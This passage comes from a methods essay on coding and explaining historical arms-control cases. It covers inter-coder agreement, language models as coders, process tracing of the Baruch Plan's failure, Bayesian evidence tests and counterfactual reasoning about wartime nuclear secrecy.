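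Weighing the attributes is the weakest part of the scheme. If two attributes suggest high distinguishability and two suggest low, the coder has to judge which matter more, and another coder could reasonably disagree. Coders note when an attribute doesn't appear in the historical record, but they must still enter high or low, so thin evidence looks the same in the table as strong evidence. The case studies behind the table make up for much of this by giving the reasons and sources for each value at length.

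### Rockets, from evidence to code

A long-range rocket can carry a warhead or launch a satellite. Vaynman and Volpe code these two uses as hard to distinguish between 1944 and 1970, and easy afterwards.

For the early period, they rely mainly on how the two superpowers developed their rockets. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik I, in October 1957 on a modified R-7 missile, which had become operational as a weapon only two months earlier. The Americans put their early Mercury capsules on modified Atlas missiles. In December 1962 US intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities".

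From about 1970, missiles and space rockets looked different. Armies kept missiles in hardened silos or on mobile launchers, mostly with solid fuel, ready to fire at short notice. Space rockets had become larger, mostly used liquid fuel, and needed days of preparation at well-known sites. The science had changed little, so the new coded value is based mostly on how the rockets were deployed. Integration stayed low throughout because long-range rockets had few uses and were very expensive. In 2022 dollars, a Titan II missile cost $20.7 million and its hardened site another $78 million.

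The outcomes changed too. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers with extensive inspections, the Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and the talks failed. In the 1970s the United States no longer demanded inspections, and the two powers agreed to limits in the SALT treaties. The 1962 intelligence report is useful evidence because it predates the talks, so the value for distinguishability doesn't depend on the outcome.

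Vaynman and Volpe also grade how well each episode supports their theory. They grade the failed freeze as strong support, which is questionable. Their theory suggests that states can tolerate intrusive inspections of a technology with few uses, because inspectors will learn little else. Yet the Soviets refused inspections, and American officials privately worried that inspectors would learn about US warheads. The Soviets also expected to catch up soon and did not want to freeze their disadvantage. Vaynman and Volpe report all of this, so readers can judge for themselves. But they also count the nuclear case, where states accepted inspectors, as support for the same hypothesis, so the codebook needs a rule for what would count against that hypothesis.

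### What the dataset shows about arms control

Vaynman and Volpe found the following pattern across the 29 episodes.

| Easy to distinguish? | Highly integrated? | Episodes | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Limits on long-range missiles after 1970 and on weapons in space before 1970 |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Some limits in many cases, with restricted inspections or none |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
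| No | Yes | 5 | The Biological Weapons Convention; none on cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles or space weapons after 1970 |

The association is in the direction they expected, but it depends on few episodes. The bottom row, which they call the dead zone, contains only five. They count the one agreement in that row as support for the theory, arguing that the convention's verification problems made it a flawed institution. They acknowledge that politics and the balance of power also matter, and don't claim that technology determines the result.

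Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military AI will look like civilian AI from the outside and will be in use everywhere. They recommend that governments try to regulate how states use AI instead of limiting what they possess. However, they describe AI as an enabling technology, and their rules for selecting cases exclude enabling technologies. Their forecast therefore applies the theory to a kind of technology they did not test it on.

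### A table without a codebook

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) uses a much simpler scheme. Its table lists 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and gives the date, legal status, type of restriction, motive and degree of success for each. Scharre and Lamberth define success as restraint in states' behaviour, but they describe it in their own words, using 19 different phrases. For example, they call the 1922 naval treaty and its successors "short lived", and say the ban on expanding bullets succeeded on the battlefield although civilians may still use them. They write "success unknown" for cases such as the Indian rules.

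These phrases preserve useful detail, but anyone who wants to count successes has to decide which outcomes qualify. Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 6 failed outright and another 6 worked for a time before they lapsed or collapsed. If partial successes are counted, the success rate is 85 percent (35 of 41) with the temporary ones included and 71 percent (29 of 41) without them. Coded values also go out of date. Scharre and Lamberth listed the series of US–Russian treaties that ends with New START as successful in October 2022, four months before Russia suspended its participation in it.

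The two datasets have opposite results for anti-satellite weapons. Scharre and Lamberth count control of these weapons in the 1970s and 1980s as a success because the superpowers tacitly held back from deploying them. Vaynman and Volpe count the same years as a failure because three rounds of negotiations produced no treaty. Both accounts can be true, since the first is about behaviour and the second is about agreements. A researcher who merged the tables without reading the definitions would record a contradiction.

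Scharre and Lamberth also argue that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. In their table, all six arrangements based on tacit restraint or a non-binding agreement had at least some success. But tacit restraint is mainly visible when it works. If two rivals each hoped the other would hold back and neither did, historians would probably describe an ordinary arms race, and the episode would not appear in the table.

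The table also has no columns for the causes that Scharre and Lamberth consider most important, such as a weapon's military value and how many states have to cooperate. They argue for these in prose, so readers can't check them against all 44 attempts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions, including strategic value, but it describes the ratings as the author's own qualitative assessment, and a test would need rules that other researchers can apply.

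### Agreement between coders

One way to test the rules is to have two people code the same cases separately. Suppose they sort 24 technologies into high and low distinguishability and agree on 20. Their raw agreement is 20 ÷ 24, or 0.83, but they would have agreed on some by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains how to estimate this chance agreement from how often each coder used each value. If each coder entered "high" for half of the technologies, the probability that both would enter "high" for a given technology by chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The probability for "low" is the same, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5.

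Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.83 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.67

Researchers often call kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses this convention, describes its categories as arbitrary. With only 24 technologies, a few coding decisions can also change kappa noticeably. If the coders had agreed on 18, kappa would have been 0.5, which is "moderate".

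The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. Suppose each coder enters "high" for 22 of the 24 technologies and "low" for two, but they choose different pairs as low. They still agree on 20. Chance agreement is now (22/24)² + (2/24)², or 0.85, so kappa is −0.09, slightly worse than guessing. This is a reason for concern, since the coders never agreed on a low case, but kappa alone doesn't show whether the rules are vague or low cases are just rare. Researchers should publish the full table of both coders' values, which also shows where they disagreed. Four disagreements could overturn the finding if they fall in the dead zone, but might not matter if they are spread across the dataset.

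Ordinary kappa also counts every disagreement equally. On an ordinal scale, confusing "strong" with "failing" is worse than confusing "strong" with "adequate", and weighted kappa accounts for this by giving larger disagreements more weight. No version of kappa shows whether the coders are right, because two coders who rely on the same mistaken historian can agree perfectly.

Vaynman and Volpe don't report agreement between coders, and their codebook doesn't require a second coder. Another researcher could measure agreement by recoding the 29 episodes from the published case studies, with the passages about arms control removed.

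### How V-Dem handles disagreement

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, rates political systems worldwide. It has 4,200 country experts, according to *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). Several experts answer each question about a country, such as how biased its media are against the opposition, using a scale that describes each level.

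Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, explain that V-Dem combines experts' answers using a statistical model rather than simply averaging them. The model allows for differences in how strictly experts score and how they understand the levels of the scale. If one expert consistently scores countries lower than colleagues do, the model attributes part of the low scores to the expert rather than the countries. V-Dem publishes each estimate with an upper and a lower bound, which are further apart where experts disagree more.

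The model can't remove an error that all the experts share. Some political scientists suspect that psychological biases have made the ratings too pessimistic in recent years, though others dispute this. This is hard to settle because, as Maerz points out, the experts do not record the facts behind their scores. A study of 29 episodes with two coders has too few ratings for a model like V-Dem's, but its researchers can keep the evidence notes that V-Dem lacks and repeat the analysis with each coder's values.

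### Language models as coders

Language models can now do much of this work, and they do it best when given a text to read. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (AJPS, 2026), researchers had models read whole party manifestos and score the parties on six policy dimensions. The scores typically correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues) found that models reproduced experts' annotations of Spanish news articles better than hired coders did. A good codebook seems to help models as it helps people. In *Populism Meets AI* (2025), a model given an adapted version of expert coders' training documents matched those coders in rating populist rhetoric.

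Models do worse when they answer from memory. Weidmann and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 V-Dem's questions on 53 indicators for 171 countries in 2023, without giving them any documents to read. This cost less than €150. The correlation with V-Dem's scores averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama-3.1. GPT-4o rated about 80 percent of countries as less democratic than the experts did, while Llama-3.1 rated 97 percent as more democratic. Both models came close to the experts' ratings for countries on which the experts agreed with one another, and differed most from them where the experts disagreed, which is where a researcher would most like help.

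*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe 2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, had a correlation of 0.63, no better than GPT-4o, and the best of the new models reached 0.68. More powerful models might do better. All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, as one would expect if they rely partly on a country's reputation. The newer models may also have seen the right answers, because V-Dem had published its scores before these models were trained.

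This problem is worse for historical cases. A model that codes rockets in 1964 has probably been trained on texts that say the freeze talks failed, and may have been trained on Vaynman and Volpe's answer. A researcher can reduce this risk by giving the model only documents from before the talks and requiring a quotation for every value. It also helps to check that the model follows the codebook's definition of a word like "integration" and not some other meaning. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith 2024) proposes doing this in stages, testing whether a model can handle the codebook at all before measuring its accuracy against human labels.

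Two runs of one model are not two independent coders. Llama-3.1 would probably have rated nearly every country as more democratic than the experts did on both runs, so a high kappa between the runs would show only that it was consistent. Disagreements between runs are still useful for finding hard cases, and *Large language models as a substitute for human experts* reports that accuracy rose when a human expert settled these disagreements. Maerz suggests also using models for the evidence notes. The model would gather background facts with references for each country and indicator, and V-Dem's coders would check them.

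## Tracing causes inside a case

A table of coded cases can show that an outcome tends to go with a condition, but not how the condition led to the outcome. In Vaynman and Volpe's dataset, the superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles once these had become easy to tell from space rockets. To learn whether that was the reason, a researcher would have to find out what the negotiators knew, what they told one another and what changed their minds. This is called process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps a researcher choose between explanations.

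Accurate description comes first, as Collier stresses, because nobody can explain a change of policy without knowing what the policy was before and after it. The researcher then splits an explanation into a chain of steps, in each of which a person or organisation did something because of the step before, and notes the evidence each step should have left. The researcher does the same for rival explanations, and looks for evidence that one explanation predicts and another does not.

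The failure of the Baruch Plan is a good case to practise on because several explanations for it have some evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how the plan took shape. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear facility. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan, and Baruch made it harsher. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment, and began with a survey of Soviet resources before the United States had to give up much in return.

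Baruch presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, while keeping the veto. In December ten countries voted for the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, places it in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had twelve members, matching the ten votes and two abstentions. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

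Because the episode happened only once, Zaidi and Dafoe draw their lessons more from the many decisions people made along the way than from the outcome.

### A chain and its traces

One explanation is that secrecy caused the plan to fail. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, controlled much of what officials knew about atomic weapons. He usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. The table shows each step of this explanation, with evidence from Zaidi and Dafoe.

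| Link | Trace it should have left | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Groves keeps other experts out of the debate | Security rules, complaints from the experts | Secrecy rules stifled Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard, who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner |
| Truman comes to expect a long American monopoly | Briefings, Truman's own remarks | Truman believed this in early 1946, owing to Groves's influence |
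| Baruch's team sees little need for concessions | Discussions of what failure would cost | The team preferred no deal to softer terms, expecting decades of American dominance |
| Soviet leaders refuse because of the terms | Soviet discussions that object to the terms | Public objections, but little from Stalin himself |

The evidence is good for the first three links but thin for the last. If the last link is wrong, secrecy helps explain why the Americans offered harsh terms, but not why the plan failed. A researcher who worked only from American archives could easily miss this weakness, because those archives would support most of the chain.

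### Four tests of evidence

Some traces are stronger evidence than others. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted them by four kinds of test, and Collier explains what it means for an explanation to pass or fail each one.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | What passing does to rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | The explanation stays relevant, but unconfirmed | It is slightly weaker | Weakens them slightly |
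| Hoop | The explanation stays relevant, but unconfirmed | It is eliminated | Weakens them somewhat |
| Smoking-gun | The explanation is confirmed | It is somewhat weaker | Weakens them substantially |
| Doubly decisive | The explanation is confirmed | It is eliminated | Eliminates them |

One explanation for Stalin's refusal of the Baruch Plan is that its terms would lock in an American advantage. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the plan let the United States go on making bombs through most of the process. This is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because the paper would probably have complained about this even if Stalin had refused for another reason. The explanation also faces a hoop test, since it requires that Soviet leaders knew the terms before they refused. They did, because Gromyko answered after Baruch's speech, but almost every other explanation passes this test too.

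A smoking gun would be a private note from Stalin, written in the five days between the two speeches, telling Gromyko to refuse because of the order of the stages. Failing to find one would weaken the claim only a little, because Stalin might have given the order by telephone. A full and candid record of Stalin's decision might be doubly decisive evidence, which would confirm this motive and rule out the others. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on methods for evaluating programmes, evaluators rarely have such evidence.

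Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid, because the same document can be a different kind of test depending on what the researcher already knows and how they word the hypothesis. Stalin's note would be much weaker evidence if historians knew he expected the Americans to intercept it.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes's theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, replaces the four categories with a continuous scale. For two competing explanations, it takes this form:

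posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable the first explanation seemed than the second before the researcher saw the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the evidence would be if the first explanation were true than if the second were. Suppose the two explanations seem equally probable, so the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the researcher finds a document that is four times as likely under the first. The posterior odds are then 4 to 1, and the probability of the first explanation rises from 50 to 80 percent. A reader who gave the first explanation a 20 percent chance at the start (odds of 1 to 4) would end at 50 percent.

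The same arithmetic shows why a hoop test is mainly useful when an explanation fails it. Suppose a researcher would find a record 95 percent of the time if the explanation were true and 60 percent of the time if its rival were. Starting from even odds, finding the record raises the explanation's probability only to 61 percent, but not finding it lowers the probability to 11 percent. A smoking-gun test is mainly useful when the explanation passes it. If the chances of finding the record are instead 20 percent and 2 percent, finding it raises the probability to 91 percent, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 45 percent.

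Researchers disagree about whether anyone can assign such numbers honestly. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) argues that they can and gives step-by-step guidelines. It treats a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information, so assigning one doesn't require observing a hundred Baruch Plans and counting how many failed. An appendix reworks Fairfield's earlier study of taxing economic elites in unequal democracies, replacing Van Evera's tests with explicit Bayesian analysis. Other political scientists doubted that researchers could apply the method properly or that the benefits were worth the effort. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) replied with a much more favourable view.

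Part of the dispute is about explanations that could both be true. The formula compares explanations that exclude one another, but Soviet fear and American secrecy could both have contributed to the plan's failure. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations are often compatible, in which case evidence for one need not count against the other. Charman and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing complete stories that exclude one another, even if they share causes. In their example of a murder with two suspects, the detective compares three stories: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim and Adam struck. But the number of stories grows quickly with the number of causes. Four possible causes make fifteen combinations, without counting the different ways they could have interacted.

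The doubters are right that the numbers can look more exact than they are. If two historians start from even odds, and one thinks a document is twice as likely under the first explanation while the other thinks it is eight times as likely, they will give that explanation probabilities of 67 and 89 percent. Errors also multiply. Three documents with a likelihood ratio of 2 each raise even odds to 8 to 1, but if all three repeat the same diplomat's story, the odds should be nearer 2 to 1. Still, a researcher who writes "this strongly suggests" has made the same judgement without showing it. A sensible compromise is to give a range for each ratio and report whether the conclusion holds at both ends. For people who dislike numbers, Barrenechea and Mahoney offer another option in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing*, where each piece of evidence narrows the set of possible worlds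 the researcher still has to consider.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Separating the American offer from the Soviet refusal makes the rival explanations easier to compare, because some of them apply to only one of the two.

| Explanation | What it explains | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet fear of a locked-in American advantage | The refusal | Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, thought any control body would in reality be American |
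| Cold War tension | Both | A Soviet spy scandal and a crisis over Iran came early in 1946, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of the year |
| Secrecy | The offer | Truman's belief in a long monopoly came from Groves |
| American domestic politics | The offer | Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him |
| Stalin's determination to have a bomb | The refusal | Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945 |

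The American offer became harsher between March and June 1946, as three of these explanations predict, so the details of the change are more useful for telling them apart than the change itself. Distrust of Moscow could explain why Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, but it can't easily explain why he took mining and refining away from the UN authority and left them to private industry, which made the materials harder to control. Baruch's own position explains that choice better. He was a businessman with the power to make policy, and he said he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier plan. Domestic politics and personality therefore shaped at least part of the offer.

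Tension and secrecy are harder to separate. The spy scandal that broke in February 1946 made the Soviet Union look hostile and made Americans more anxious to protect what they thought of as the atomic secret. Groves may have been the source of the press reports. A researcher who treated the scandal as independent evidence for each explanation would be counting it twice.

A complete account of the American offer would explain the failure only if Stalin would have accepted better terms. Zaidi and Dafoe think he would not have. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. They acknowledge that historians have written relatively little about the Soviet side, so the evidence for this judgement is weaker than the evidence about the American side.

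Stalin's bomb programme began ten months before Baruch spoke, so the terms of the plan can't have prompted it. But a leader who hoped for an agreement might have started a programme as insurance. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. He was well placed to know, although by then he also knew how the arms race had gone. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow was not interested in the Baruch proposals. Sobolev had less reason to make propaganda in private, but a Soviet leader who objected only to Baruch's terms could have had him deliver the same message.

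On 7 November 1946 Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, sent him a cable suggesting that the Soviet proposals include international inspection bodies. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Stalin as set against foreign inspectors, but he agreed two days later. The order of events suggests that he did so to counter American criticism, not because he had come to accept foreign inspection. On 12 October Skobel'tsyn had warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether, and Molotov's cable reported that the Americans were attacking it on this point. The inspectors would also have worked within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

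Stalin therefore had good reason to approve the change whether or not he wanted an agreement. If he was 90 percent likely to approve it when he wanted an agreement and 70 percent likely when he did not, the cable would raise a 50 percent chance that he wanted one to only 56 percent. Holloway likewise concludes that the cables show Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but not that they thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

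On balance, the evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused any likely American offer, but none of it is a smoking gun. The evidence on why the Americans made the offer they did is much better. An AI researcher can use this case with some confidence to show how secrecy distorts a government's estimate of its lead. The case gives much weaker support to claims about whether fairer terms would win over a rival. Judging what would have happened under different terms requires counterfactual reasoning, which has its own standards.

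### When the outcome varies

Process tracing is more powerful when researchers combine it with a comparison. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) asks why the United States helped the Soviet Union, and later Russia, make nuclear weapons safer but was much less forthcoming with China. Ding proposes two causes, the technology's complexity and the level of trust between the two countries. Officials can pass on the idea behind a simple safeguard without revealing much. Sharing a complex one requires engineers from both sides to discuss in detail how it works, which risks exposing weapon designs, so it depends on trust.

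Ding's cases differ in their outcomes, whereas the Baruch Plan has only one, so a researcher can check whether the proposed causes were present where help went ahead and missing where it did not. An obvious rival explanation is that Washington helped when relations were good and stopped when they soured. In that case, simple and complex help should stop together, but if Ding is right, simple help should continue after trust has gone. The written records should also differ. Officials who refused a request because of the technology should have written about what the engineers would reveal, while those who refused because of the political climate should have written about Congress, the press or the other government's conduct.

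RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on one of these cases, American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, a technology for keeping control of nuclear weapons. RAND concludes that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. That may be right, but contact and cooperation could both result from better relations between governments. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to check whether the contacts came first and whether the officials who approved the cooperation relied on them. RAND's more cautious advice is to avoid technical matters with China and concentrate on risk management protocols or incident reporting. This fits Ding's theory, since neither requires much trust between engineers.

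### Common failures

Authors often present a chronology as if it were a causal mechanism. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts that the UN commission dissolved in 1952 and that a much weaker agency began partial measures in 1957. Though unsure which lessons matter most, Signore Galilei draws one for superintelligent AI, that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial enforcement. The sequence of events is accurate, but it doesn't show that the proposed monopoly caused the failure. *Pravda*'s first detailed attack was about the order of the stages, and Baruch had already narrowed the monopoly by leaving mining to private firms. The missing evidence would be a Soviet document that gives the authority's ownership of nuclear facilities as a reason to refuse the plan.

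Other papers give a cause without considering a rival explanation. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty, and recommends making it politically easier for them to do so. Soviet insistence on the veto fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with Stalin wanting a bomb, in which case ControlAI's remedy would not have helped. Almost any failed treaty can be blamed on sovereignty, so the explanation needs a test that it could fail.

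The third failure is to treat the absence of a record as proof that something did not happen. A missing record is good evidence only if the event would probably have left one that the researcher could find. In "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story that Collier uses for teaching, a dog's silence matters because it would have barked at a stranger. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Stalin privately discussed accepting a softer plan. If such a discussion would have left a findable record 90 percent of the time, finding none lowers the probability to 9 percent. If it would have left one only 10 percent of the time, finding none lowers the probability only to 47 percent. Most of the documents Holloway describes date from the last three months of 1946, so they provide little evidence about why Stalin refused the plan in June.

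American records have similar gaps. One apparent reason for Groves's confidence was his effort to buy up the world's supply of nuclear fuel, which he did not mention in debates because he considered it a state secret. A historian who had only the minutes of those debates might conclude that uranium had nothing to do with his forecast.

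## Judging what would have happened otherwise

The claim that harsh terms caused the Baruch Plan to fail implies that it might have succeeded with milder ones. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some event or decision had been different. Every claim that an intervention worked includes one. For example, if the Asilomar guidelines prevented accidents, laboratories would have had more accidents without them. Fearon (1991) observes in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers with few cases routinely compare what happened with an imagined case in which the suspected cause is missing, and that they sometimes only mention the imagined case.

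Stating the counterfactual in full can expose a weak claim. Many histories treat the letter that Einstein and Szilárd sent President Roosevelt in 1939 as the start of the Manhattan Project, which implies that without it the United States would have built the bomb later or not at all. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian doubts this. The letter led to a small committee that paid for experiments, and Wellerstein suspects that another part of the government would soon have set up a similar one. The push to build a bomb came from a 1941 British report. The committee's chairman did not pass it on, so a British emissary had to cross the Atlantic to persuade American scientists of its conclusions. The letter therefore started official American work on fission but probably didn't lead to an earlier bomb. Wellerstein calls this speculative, since the committee also recruited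 scientists who might otherwise have gone into other war work.

### Standards for a counterfactual

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. They call the imagined change the antecedent and its supposed result the consequent. Connecting principles are the assumptions about what else would change or stay the same. Most of the examples below come from Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015).

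| Standard | What the analyst must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify the antecedent and the consequent | "No assassination in 1914" could mean that the gunman missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, or that he missed him and killed his wife. Austria might have reacted differently to each |
| Consistency | Use connecting principles that don't contradict the antecedent or one another | Robert Fogel imagined an American economy with cars but no railroads, although the technology behind cars would have made railroads possible |
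| Minimal rewrite | Change as little known history as possible | A few ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore president. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have needed a different past |
| Fit with theory and statistics | Connect antecedent to consequent by established generalisations | Assassinations of leaders affect the likelihood of war, while failed attempts do not, so it matters who leads a country |
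| Projectability | Rely on a generalisation with implications that others can check in real cases | If publishing a discovery helps rivals, rivals should have acted on the discoveries that did appear in print |

Under the minimal-rewrite rule, Levy accepts an option that leaders nearly chose, but not one they rejected because it would have been too politically damaging at home, since the analyst would then have to change domestic politics as well. This makes a softer Baruch Plan a doubtful antecedent. Truman could easily have picked another negotiator, but he chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him.

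Levy also revises the criteria. International relations has few well-established laws, so Levy would accept other evidence where statistics are lacking, such as documents recording what leaders intended to do. Levy also asks whether later events would have returned history to its original course. Many people blame the American escalation in Vietnam on a Vietcong attack on the base at Pleiku in 1965, but the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. Finally, Levy wants analysts to test each counterfactual against a rival one.

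### Why long chains lose credibility

In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and their result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Leo Szilárd wanted the figure kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but their senior colleague George Pegram eventually took Szilárd's side, and the figure stayed secret. *Scientists with a Secret* (Weart 1976) suggests that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

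For publication to have given Germany a bomb, at least five things would have had to happen:

1. German physicists read the American result and believed it.
2. They obtained enough sufficiently pure graphite.
3. The army paid for a large reactor.
4. The reactor worked and produced enough plutonium.
5. They turned the plutonium into a bomb before Germany's defeat in May 1945.

Suppose each step had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it. The probability of all five is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, even though each step is likely on its own. At 90 percent each, the probability is 59 percent. If the chance of getting pure graphite were 10 percent and the others stayed at 80, the probability would fall to 4 percent. These figures cover only this route to a bomb, and Germany might have found another.

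Longer chains usually also cover more time, which gives unrelated events more chances to intervene. Levy therefore puts more trust in short-range predictions. Each detail added to an imagined history also makes it more vivid but less probable. It is much safer to claim that German physicists would have taken a second look at graphite than that Germany would have had a bomb.

### Whether secrecy slowed the German programme

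Grace's 2015 study of Szilárd, based on historical sources and two interviews, concluded that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", as MIRI's summary puts it. This means on average across all the ways events might have gone, so the efforts could have been worthwhile even if they made no difference in the end. Whether they actually made a difference depends on which secret is being considered.

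Szilárd's first campaign to stop physicists publishing on fission failed. In February 1939 he wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that they might need to do this, and that a cable would follow if they decided to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. At the end of March, Szilárd and his friends cabled a definite plan in which scientists would send papers to journals to establish who was first, the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts.

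British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. The French refused. They did not expect everyone to keep to the pact, they feared losing funds if others published first, and a mistaken news release had led them to think that the Americans had already announced the same discovery. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Georg Joos then wrote to the German education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office.

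A French agreement would have needed only a small change to history. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. But German physicists would probably have approached their government soon anyway. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing about fission. German physicists knew about fission too, and could read the French paper from March. A pact would probably have delayed the start of the German programme, perhaps by months.

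The second campaign, in 1940, succeeded. Szilárd held back his own paper on reactors as well as the carbon figure, and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that suggested a route to plutonium. By the summer, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was screening American papers on fission. Weart argues that Turner's paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans. But Ord reports that they worked out the idea themselves in July 1940, about two months after Turner, so suppressing his paper can't have delayed them much.

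That leaves the carbon figure, which Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025) re-examine in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, using German wartime reports. The physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite from Siemens in January 1941 and concluded that it was unsuitable. He overestimated how many neutrons pure carbon absorbs, partly because he didn't know that his sample contained boron, a strong absorber. But the sample was too impure. Its impurities absorbed as much as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 for the graphite that Fermi used in the first working reactor in December 1942.

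The Germans also discovered the boron without American help. Wilhelm Hanle reported it within months of Bothe's test, and the army knew about it when it reviewed the programme in February 1942. The army still rejected graphite because it thought purer graphite was practically impossible to make. Siemens had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and German steelmakers were desperately short of any coke. The Americans had been lucky to find an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania.

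Publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might still have helped the Germans a little. It matched one that Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939, so Bothe might have looked harder for impurities. After the war a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, though Fermi's reactor needed about 250 tons. Soviet physicists did publish work on graphite as a moderator in 1940, and Ord finds that the countries that needed the information seem not to have noticed. The Germans might not have acted on Fermi's result either, and if they had, they would still have lacked enough pure graphite. Secrecy over carbon therefore probably made little difference to the German programme. The shortage of pure graphite also counts against Ord's account, in which it was relatively easy to acquire and the German choice was due to a faulty measurement.

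### How long a leading project could keep its advantage

Ord's case against postponing AI safety work depends on how long a leading project could keep its secrets. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, Ord expects key ideas to leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time for safety work.

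The evidence that ideas leaked is strong. British scientists summarised their work on the bomb in July 1941, and the Soviet spy John Cairncross had sent Moscow a summary by September, which fits Ord's lower figure of two months. The upper figure is less certain. Moscow learned in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, about two years after American chemists isolated plutonium but nearly three years after American physicists first worked out the idea.

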